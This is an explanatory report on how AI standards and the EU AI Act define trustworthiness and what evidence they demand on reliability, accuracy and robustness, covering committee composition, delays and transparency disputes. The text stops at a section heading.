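# How AI standards define trustworthiness and what evidence they ask for

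## What are AI standards and guidelines, and when do they bind?

AI standards and guidelines are documents that list the properties an AI system should have before people rely on it, such as reliable performance, suitable data and the absence of unfair bias. They also describe how an organisation can show that its system has these properties. Governments, expert groups and standards bodies have produced many of them since the late 2010s. Many are advice, which a company can ignore without legal consequences, and a few are law. Many others are technical standards, which are voluntary but, in the European Union, can determine who has the burden of proof when an authority questions a product. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the main law that gives standards this role, and most of the standards meant to support it are still drafts.

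### How developers build a system from data

Most of these systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by developers. Developers run a training procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs on the examples are close to the correct ones. For example, a bank could train a model to predict which borrowers will repay, using a hundred thousand past loans whose outcomes it knows.

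The bank's developers would split the loans into three sets, which *Article 3* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act defines by purpose. They would use training data to fit the model's parameters. They would use validation data to evaluate the trained system and to tune settings that training does not learn, such as the size of the model or the length of the training run. Validation data also show when a model has merely memorised its examples (overfitting) or has learned too little from them (underfitting). The developers would use testing data for an independent evaluation to confirm the expected performance before the system goes on the market.

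The last two sets look alike but differ in how people use them. Developers may check the validation score fifty times and change the model after each check. The score then overstates the model's performance on new loans, because they have kept whichever version did well on the loans in the validation set. A test set gives a fair estimate only as long as nobody has used it to choose anything.

### Four kinds of document

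Ethical guidelines state values. For example, in 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which list seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and fairness. The group included questions for self-assessment but set no pass mark, and no court can fine a company for failing to meet the guidelines.

Voluntary frameworks turn values into tasks that an organisation can plan and assign. NIST, the US standards institute, published the best-known one, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, in 2023. It groups the tasks under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. NIST does not certify organisations that follow it.

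Technical standards are more exact and come out of a formal procedure. At world level the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write them together, through a joint AI committee called SC 42 in which national delegations comment and vote. Their publications differ in weight:

- An international standard has been through the full procedure and can contain requirements.
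- A technical specification can also contain requirements, but the committee publishes it while the subject is still moving or agreement on a full standard is out of reach, and reviews it after a few years.
- A technical report only informs.

The title of a standards document shows what type of document it is. ISO/IEC 42001:2023, on management systems for AI, is a full standard; ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024, on unwanted bias, is a specification; and ISO/IEC TR 20226:2025, on environmental sustainability, is a report. European titles also use labels, with "EN" for a full standard and "pr" in front of a draft. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, SC 42 had published 44 documents by July 2026 and had 48 more in preparation. Its European counterpart had published 18 and was working on 35. Those totals include both documents that set requirements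 and documents that only give background. One European draft is a technical report that explains how the AI Act standards fit together. According to its abstract, in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, it contains neither guidance nor requirements.

Law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems under the AI Act risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Law is also free to read, whereas standards bodies usually sell their standards. That difference narrowed a little in March 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

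### "Shall", "should", "may" and "can"

The drafting rules of ISO and IEC fix the meaning of four verbs that determine whether a clause in a standard is binding. "Shall" marks a requirement. If an invented clause says "The organisation shall record the origin of each dataset", an organisation that keeps no such record does not conform. With "should", the same clause becomes a recommendation, and the organisation can do something else and still conform, though an auditor may well ask why. "May" grants permission, as in "The organisation may keep the record in electronic form." "Can" only states what is possible, as in "Gaps in the record can hide duplicate data."

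In a voluntary standard, even "shall" binds only organisations that claim to follow the standard or have promised a customer that they will. In the articles of a law, "shall" creates a legal duty. Under Article 10 of the AI Act, for example, high-risk systems trained on data "shall be developed" from datasets that meet its quality criteria, and providers cannot opt out. EU laws also open with numbered recitals, which give reasons, use "should" and create no duties by themselves. The promise that supporting standards will be ready in time is in a recital, so it is not binding on its own.

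### Whom the AI Act binds

The Act places most of its duties on the provider. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applications and a supermarket chain uses it, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

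How much the provider must do depends on the use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk, from banned practices down to systems that pose minimal risk. The requirements that concern standards apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, assessing credit or identifying people by their faces. It is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment. A provider whose system has an Annex III use can still conclude that it poses no significant risk of harm and is therefore not high-risk, but must document that assessment before the system goes on the market.

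For high-risk systems, Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act set requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for meeting these requirements. The wording is broad. For example, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but no article gives a number or a test for it.

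### How a requirement becomes a standard

That vagueness is deliberate. Since 1985, EU legislators have set the essential requirements for products and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The procedure for the AI Act has five steps.

The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023 and replaced that request after the Act was adopted. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements). The Commission asked for objectively verifiable criteria and test methods "where applicable". Each standard must also include an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act and lists the requirements the standard doesn't cover.

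The European Commission asked CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, to draft standards for the AI Act. The members of both organizations are national standards bodies. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which experts join through their national body. Commission officials observe its meetings but do not draft. The committee can adopt ISO/IEC texts that suit the Act, but often they do not. For example, the Commission found that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard.

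At the enquiry stage, the national bodies circulate the draft in their own countries, collect comments and vote, usually within twelve weeks. The committee then works through the comments, and a second, formal vote normally follows before publication.

Publication by CEN and CENELEC does not give a standard legal effect. The Commission first examines whether the text reflects the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

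**Presumption of conformity.** From then on, a high-risk system that conforms to the standard "shall be presumed" to meet the requirements the standard covers, under Article 40(1) in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system must show that it fails to meet those requirements. A provider can legally choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to build its own case for compliance from scratch.

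The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so a provider following a standard on datasets gets no presumption on cybersecurity. An authority can also rebut the presumption, and only harmonised standards provide it. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can sign a code of practice that the Commission has endorsed, but doing so does not give them the presumption. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for such models.

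Standards are less voluntary for some manufacturers, though. Certain product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system.

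### Late standards and a postponed law

The standards were first due in April 2025. The Commission, which described the subject as technically complex and novel, moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that too. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called exceptional measures, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its enquiry, there would be no formal vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. This saves months, but a first edition can be published with known objections unanswered.

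The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed some of the law's deadlines, citing delays in the standards and in the appointment of national authorities. Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the regulation, dated 8 July 2026, entered into force on 27 July. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III, due to apply from 2 August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

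The new dates also determine which systems are exempt. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. If at least one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the exemption extends to later units of the same type and model. The exemption is not permanent for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

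One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has completed the whole process. It was published in July 2026 and gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything," but a provider that adopted it in August could use it only as guidance and did not yet have a presumption of conformity.

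It is still unclear whether the presumption covers the duty to run a quality management system. Article 40(1) ties the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, but that duty, set out in Article 17, is in Section 3. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, wrote that the standard would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. The 2026 amendment left the wording of Article 40(1) unchanged, but it added a passage on future joint standards that mentions a presumption for both sections, so the legislators seem to assume that the presumption covers Section 3 too.

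The other standards, including the drafts on data, bias and risk management, were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. As of December 2026, the first high-risk requirements are a year away, and the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC expires before then, on 28 February 2027.

The table lists the main documents and their legal force.

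| Document | Issuer | Legal force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) | Expert group appointed by the European Commission | None | Values and seven broad requirements |
| *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) | NIST | Voluntary | Organising work on AI risk |
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | ISO and IEC | Voluntary | Concepts and vocabulary |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | ISO and IEC | Voluntary; no presumption under the AI Act | Management system for AI |
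| ISO/IEC 5259 series | ISO and IEC | Voluntary | Data quality |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 | ISO and IEC | Voluntary; technical specification | Treatment of unwanted bias |
| EN 18286:2026 | CEN and CENELEC | Voluntary; cited in the Official Journal | Quality management system for the AI Act |
| prEN 18228, prEN 18283, prEN 18284 | CEN and CENELEC | None yet; drafts | Risk management, bias, datasets |
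| AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, amended 2026 | European Parliament and Council | Binding; high-risk rules from December 2027 and August 2028 | Duties of providers and deployers |

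## What do they mean by a trustworthy AI system, and whose expectations count?

ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Three of their documents use nearly the same words: TR 24028 (2020), a report on trustworthiness in AI; ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the general AI vocabulary; and TS 5723 (2022), a specification devoted to the term itself. None of them lists properties that every system must have. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* and note that under TS 5723 the relevant characteristics depend on the system, its technology and data, and the sector. A route planner and a cancer-screening tool can both be trustworthy in this sense, although developers test them for different things.

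### Taking the definition apart

A stakeholder is anyone who affects an AI system or is affected by it. The stakeholders in the program that ranks job applications for a supermarket chain include the software company, the chain's managers and every applicant, even though applicants never use the program and may not know it exists. The managers may want a list of ten good candidates by noon. An applicant may expect not to be rejected because she spent two years caring for a parent. The definition contains no rule for ranking these expectations or excluding unreasonable ones.

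The definition also sets no minimum for the expectations a system must meet. Suppose the chain's contract requires the program to place 60 per cent of qualified applicants in the top half of the list, and an auditor measures 63 per cent. The program verifiably meets the chain's expectation. Yet random ordering would put about 50 per cent there, and the program still leaves more than a third of qualified applicants in the bottom half. On this definition, a provider can even make a system more trustworthy without changing its code, by lowering what people expect of it, for instance with a page of warnings.

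The ISO/IEC definition gives a more sensible result when a program ranks applicants very well but its provider lets nobody see test results or logs. The program is not trustworthy under this definition, because nobody can verify that it meets any expectation. However, the definition doesn't specify who must be able to verify this. A provider that can rerun its tests on thousands of past applications can check much more than a rejected applicant who has only one letter.

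*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) defines trustworthiness by commitments instead of expectations. It builds on the philosopher Hawley, for whom trusting someone to do something means believing that they have committed to it and relying on them to keep the commitment. An AI system is then trustworthy if it upholds a set of commitments suited to its intended use, such as a level of accuracy or a safeguard against bias, each written in what Ferrario calls a contract. Written commitments are easier to check, but the provider usually writes the contract, so expectations that applicants hold but nobody wrote down are not counted. Whether trustworthiness is defined by expectations or commitments, only a minimum set from outside, by a law, a customer or a standard, can stop a provider from choosing low targets.

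Academic usage is no more settled. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) screened 235 papers from two AI ethics conferences and analysed the 43 that dealt substantively with trustworthiness, using TS 5723 as their reference. They concluded that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it. They also pointed out that researchers use the word both for a property of the system and for a user's impression of it. In the standards, it means the property, which is separate from whether people's trust follows that property and is therefore warranted.

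### The European and American lists

The expert group behind the EU's 2019 guidelines filled in the content that ISO and IEC left open. In its view trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and the group turned this into seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
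- accountability

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023 also lists seven items, which it calls characteristics. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

The table shows where reliability, data quality and bias appear in these lists and in the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

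| Document | Reliability | Data quality | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) | One of the example characteristics | "Quality" and "integrity" are examples, but not for data in particular | Not among the examples |
| EU expert group (2019) | Part of technical robustness and safety | Part of privacy and data governance | Part of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| NIST framework (2023) | In the heading "valid and reliable" | No characteristic of its own | In the heading on fairness |
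| AI Act, Articles 9 to 15 | Under accuracy and robustness, in Article 15 | Article 10 | Mainly in Article 10, as part of data governance |

Every row includes reliability, though often as part of another property. The placement of bias varies more. The EU's expert group treated it as a matter of fairness between people, whereas the Act treats it mostly as a fault to look for in datasets. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe how the Act turned the expert group's ideas into the binding duties of Articles 9 to 15. Those duties do not include societal and environmental well-being. They argue that, under the Act, a system counts as trustworthy if it keeps meeting requirements specified in advance, which is a narrower idea than the expert group's.

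In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government told NIST to revise its framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan did not mention the heading "harmful bias managed", so whether it stays depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. On a narrow reading, an organisation following the framework would still compare a system's error rates between groups, because a large gap is a performance fault whatever one thinks of diversity policy. On a broad reading, NIST could remove the whole heading. The table uses the 2023 wording.

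### Why reliability is not enough

Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Whether a system is reliable therefore depends on what is required of it. An exam-scoring program, for example, might be required to give marks within one grade of the human examiners' marks for 95 per cent of essays, and do so all season without an outage. If the examiners had habitually marked down pupils who wrote in a regional dialect, and the program learned to do the same, it would be reliable but consistently unfair to those pupils.

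This is one reason why NIST pairs "reliable" with "valid", meaning that the system fulfils the purpose people have for it. NIST treats the pair as the base for the other characteristics, because reliability is necessary for trustworthiness but not sufficient. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a psychological account of trust between people, by Malle, in which reliability is only one of five elements, alongside competence, transparency, benevolence and ethical integrity. Software has no benevolence, but the provider's conduct can stand in for it. Reliability figures don't measure that conduct, such as whether the company repairs a fault that harms only people who are not its customers.

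An engineer could reasonably define a trustworthy system as one that reliably meets its requirements, provided those requirements cover fairness, privacy and explanations. Much of the standards work takes this approach. But somebody first has to decide what the requirements include, and the pupils in the example had no say in that decision.

### When the properties conflict

Ferrario's main example is a hypothetical hospital emergency department where an AI system sorts incoming patients into high and low priority. Then an outbreak of respiratory disease hits older people hardest, and the patients no longer resemble those in the data the provider used to develop the system. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also changes the fairness constraints to reduce disparities by age, and adds counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different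 for a patient to receive high priority. The hospital's engineers make further changes.

Accuracy remains stable, so a monthly report giving only accuracy would show no problem. But clinicians notice that the explanations for different patients have become similar and uninformative, which makes them of little use in conversations with families. Some clinicians say they no longer trust the system, while the provider insists that it is still the same one. Ferrario does not isolate which change made the explanations worse. Retraining was meant to keep the system fitted to its patients, and the new constraints were meant to make it fairer, but together they made the explanations much less useful to the hospital.

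Transparency can also make a system harder to use. Ferrario and Hatherley examine what happens when a provider updates a model and the same input produces a different output. Telling users nothing undermines their reliance on what they had learned about the system, but telling them about every update buries the important changes among trivial ones, and a clinician in acute care has no time to read any of them. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users only about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the output, which again requires someone to choose the threshold.

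The literature disagrees on whether to settle such conflicts by combining everything into a single score. Ferrario's framework includes a function that combines all the commitments into one level of trustworthiness, which is convenient for monitoring a system over time. Raza and colleagues advise against a single score. They rate a system from 0 to 4 on eight dimensions, including fairness, robustness and efficiency, and report the scores separately. With equal weights, a system that scored 0 on fairness and 4 on the other seven dimensions would average 3.5, halfway between "good" and "excellent" on their scale.

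The framework allows a weighted total for a particular decision if evaluators declare and justify the weights before scoring. It has no default weights because the right ones depend on the context. Some failures override the normal scoring. For example, if the rate of unsafe actions reaches 20 per cent, the safety score is zero, however well the system does on other safety tests. The framework still needs trials in practice, but keeping the scores separate seems better for decisions about people, because a system's speed doesn't help an applicant from a group it treats badly.

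### Who sits on the committees

Definitions that leave so much open give a lot of power to whoever completes them. Internationally, the ISO/IEC committee SC 42 does this. It has 48 participating members, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. For the AI Act, JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, completes the definitions.

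The number of those experts who work for industry is disputed. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, described the committees as heavily skewed towards the tech industry. According to Euronews's (2025) summary of the count, 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Almost a quarter of these represented US companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. Civil society made up 9 per cent of the committee.

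The European Commission relies on a different count, from a survey JTC 21 ran of its own participants in spring 2025. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces with the committee's task group on inclusiveness, reports 146 responses from 195 eligible participants and cautions that the sample may not be representative. If all the non-respondents worked in industry, a bare majority of respondents would be only about 38 per cent of eligible participants.

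The two counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. Without the 24 people from consultancies, companies make up only 38 per cent of Corporate Europe Observatory's total. A self-employed consultant could well have ticked "independent" in the committee's survey, and whether that label fits depends on their clients. Outsiders cannot find out who those clients are. CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, and under their code of conduct, participants are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

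Having seats is not the same as having votes, and the national bodies sometimes refuse a draft. The quality management standard, now EN 18286, failed its first vote in January 2026 because it had too little support, both in the number of national members in favour and in the count weighted by population. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments, and the committee reworked the text before its approval in June. This is decent evidence against the idea that a few companies can push a text through, but it does not show who influences the national bodies. In the European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review* (2024), a survey of member states, 8 of the 14 that answered had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups and academics take part in national standardisation.

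### What consumer and labour bodies can do

EU law gives public funding and a recognised role in standardisation to four organisations: Small Business Standards for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for environmental groups and ETUC for workers. All four follow the work of JTC 21, but how active they are varies widely. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS seems mostly to observe. Small Business Standards chairs the group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC has led the inclusiveness task group since the committee set it up in January 2023, and ANEC more recently joined as co-chair. Other groups also take part, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies.

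Consumer groups have had some influence. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a notice on the approval of EN 18286, reports that ANEC contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability. The notice does not identify any clause that changed as a result.

Money and time limit what these bodies can do. On average the EU pays ANEC 1.37 million euros a year in operating grants, ECOS 833,000 and ETUC 366,000, while Small Business Standards has received 1.65 million in grants for specific activities. These sums cover all their standardisation work, of which AI is a small part. The Commission says the grants offset most of the costs, but acknowledges that the organisations struggle with long procedures, the cost of taking part and a shortage of people who know how standards work. A large software company, by contrast,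 can pay an engineer to sit on a committee for three years.

### The case for technical committees

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, give several good reasons for leaving detail to standards committees. Lawmakers cannot settle every question in a field that moves this fast, and a general law is not tied to one technology. Providers gain legal certainty from a standard they can follow, and the committees connect European rules with work in other countries. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, also see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice.

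The Commission says it is reasonable for companies to take an active part in writing standards, because turning legal requirements into specifications takes the expertise of people who build AI systems, and because companies are the main users of the result. This is hard to dispute when the task is to write a reproducible accuracy test. The argument that standards bodies are faster than legislators is weaker. Davis and Schmidt call them "more agile", but JTC 21 missed two deadlines and the legislators ended up postponing the law.

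Expertise in testing does not help much with questions such as how large a gap in error rates between women and men is acceptable. Galvagna (2023) wrote in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Davis and Schmidt describe a dilemma that commentators have raised. A committee can answer such questions itself, though it arguably has no mandate to, or it can seek consensus among members with diverging interests, which may be impossible while experts still disagree about how to detect and reduce bias. A committee can avoid the dilemma by writing a vague standard, but that gives the provider little guidance. The Commission has told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights, which does more to address their lack of knowledge than their lack of mandate. Davis and Schmidt acknowledge that criticising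 the arrangement is easier than finding a better one within the EU's chosen approach.

CEN and CENELEC reply that their work on AI has gone beyond their usual practice. They point to a public website for the committee, a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers, and the public enquiry, which is open to any interested party. At a summit in December 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU also issued a joint statement promising international AI standards for an inclusive, open and fair future (ISO, *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025), but excluded groups cannot enforce such a statement.

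### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory put its concerns to the European Commission before publishing its report. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission called transparency a key principle of standardisation and cited the code of conduct that all participants must respect, which also protects their anonymity.

On 16 July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards must come from an open and accountable process, because the EU's Court of Justice treated them as part of EU law in the 2016 *James Elliott* case. It also argued that the Commission must ensure this, because it plays a central part in the process. The group wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups: published affiliations, consultants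 who name their clients, public minutes and a better balance of interests.

The Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail. It has seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail of the technical requirements. It rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a sound objection to banning conflicts of interest, but it does not answer the milder demand that people declare their interests publicly. On that point the Commission said only that disclosing the composition of the groups, or the content they produce, could affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that the impact would need to be assessed.

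The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision. She found no maladministration, as the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to bring in more civil society groups. But she also encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to get more openness from the standards bodies, and made a series of non-binding suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a news item published two days later, led with that request rather than the finding of no maladministration.

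### Who may read the standards

The critics have had more success in a separate dispute over access to the finished standards, for which the standards bodies hold copyright. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, and the Commission refused. They challenged the refusal, and in March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in favour of disclosure, reasoning that such standards form part of EU law because they have legal effects.

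The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes the reference to it, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of that law. The Commission says it must refuse requests for these documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anjinho was more cautious in a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that the Court had dealt with finished and approved standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

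Even on the Commission's reading, the ruling has covered EN 18286 since October 2026. It does not yet cover the European drafts on datasets and bias, and it does not cover ISO/IEC TS 12791, the existing specification on unwanted bias, which is not a harmonised standard.

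## What must be shown about reliability?

A provider who claims a system is reliable has to state what the system must do, for how long and under which conditions, and then show how often it fails. General AI standards explain how to measure and record this, but they give almost no guidance on how many failures are too many.

### Four properties on one example

A waterworks might use a program to estimate the chlorine in drinking water from cheap sensors in the hours between laboratory samples. Too little chlorine lets bacteria grow, so the operators would adjust the dose when the estimate changes.

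The program's accuracy is how close its estimates are to the true values or, in the definition Raza and colleagues use, to values people accept as true. Here the laboratory supplies those values. Suppose the estimates are off by 0.05 milligrams per litre on average.

Functional correctness is the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision the task needs. The term comes from software engineering, and the quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 applies it to AI systems. If the operators need estimates within 0.1 milligrams and 97 in 100 are that close, the program is functionally correct 97 per cent of the time. The average error can be within 0.1 milligrams even when some errors are much larger. If 97 estimates are off by 0.02 milligrams and three by 1 milligram, the average error is about 0.05 milligrams.

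A reliability requirement specifies how long a system must perform accurately and under what conditions. The waterworks might require an estimate accurate to within 0.1 milligrams every ten minutes for a year, with sensors that staff clean weekly. Both a wrong estimate and an outage would count as failures. At 144 estimates a day, a program that is correct 97 per cent of the time would fail about four times a day.

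Robustness is the ability to keep performing when inputs or conditions differ from those expected, for instance when a storm washes soil into the reservoir or algae coat a sensor. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards under the AI Act, separates "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". The claim that a program is robust is therefore vague until the provider names the performance that should hold (errors below 0.1 milligrams) and the disturbance it should withstand (a sensor half covered in algae).

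Evaluators define these terms differently. Raza and colleagues, for example, score reliability as part of robustness and resistance to deliberate attack as part of safety. A reader comparing two test reports therefore has to check what each term covers in each report.

### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

In the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This comes close to requiring reliability, though the article does not use the word. The chlorine program would fall under the article as a safety component in the water supply, one of the uses listed in Annex III.

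Providers must declare the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to state the robustness and cybersecurity for which they have tested the system. This duty is more concrete than the requirement for an "appropriate" level, because a deployer can hold a provider to a declared figure.

Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also remove or reduce the risk that its mistakes return as training data. This could happen if the chlorine program learned from doses that operators had set on its advice.

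The article's last paragraph covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. These include data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data, and adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err. Machine-learning researchers often discuss adversarial examples under robustness, so an engineer and a lawyer can use "robustness" to refer to different tests. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to align the legal and technical terms for people who write standards and benchmarks.

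Instead of setting figures, Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods "as appropriate", without a deadline.

### Which standards supply the detail

The table lists the main documents, with the status of the ISO/IEC and European texts in 2026.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | First edition 2023; new edition in development |
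| ISO/IEC 4213 | Performance measurement | Specification from 2022 on classification; broader standard in development |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | Two parts published; a third in draft |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI | In development |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy in general | Project opened August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness in general | Project opened August 2026 |
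| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft; enquiry opened May 2026 |

A quality model is a structured list of properties that a product can have. ISO/IEC 25059 adapts the quality model for ordinary software by adding properties such as robustness and the user's ability to control the system. The standard also allows for a trained model getting some inputs wrong, so the provider has to measure how often it is correct.

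ISO/IEC 4213 covers how to measure performance. Suppose the waterworks has a second program that raises an alarm when the water is contaminated, which happens on one day in 200. A program that never raises the alarm is right on 99.5 per cent of days but useless. The failure shows up when two other measures are used. Sensitivity is the share of contaminated days on which the alarm sounds, here zero, and specificity is the share of clean days on which it stays silent, here 100 per cent. The 2022 specification covered only tasks like this one, where a system sorts cases into classes. According to Portail Qualité, the new standard will also cover regression (estimating a quantity, as the chlorine program does), clustering and recommendation.

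The 24029 series offers two ways to test robustness. Its second part covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that no input within a stated range can push the output beyond a limit. For example, a proof might show that no sensor error of up to 2 per cent moves the chlorine estimate by more than 0.1 milligrams. Such proofs become very hard for large networks. The draft third part, from ISO/IEC, covers statistical methods, in which testers sample many disturbed inputs and count the failures. Testers explore far more of the possible inputs this way, but they can miss a rare failure that a proof would have caught.

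NIST's texts on testing are also still drafts. In July 2025 it released an outline for a "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A zero draft is a preliminary text for standards bodies to develop. In January 2026 NIST released a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models.

Europe now has separate drafts on general accuracy and robustness. A single draft, prEN 18229-2, used to cover both, and the robustness guide from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, still refers to it. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project record at the German standards institute DIN, now lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5, both begun on 4 August 2026. Part 2 has become the draft on transparency, although its entry at DIN still had the old title above an abstract about transparency. The Commission's request also lists accuracy and robustness separately, as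 StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* shows.

According to its abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will provide terminology, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector", so a single passing threshold for all sectors is unlikely.

### Why general standards set almost no pass marks

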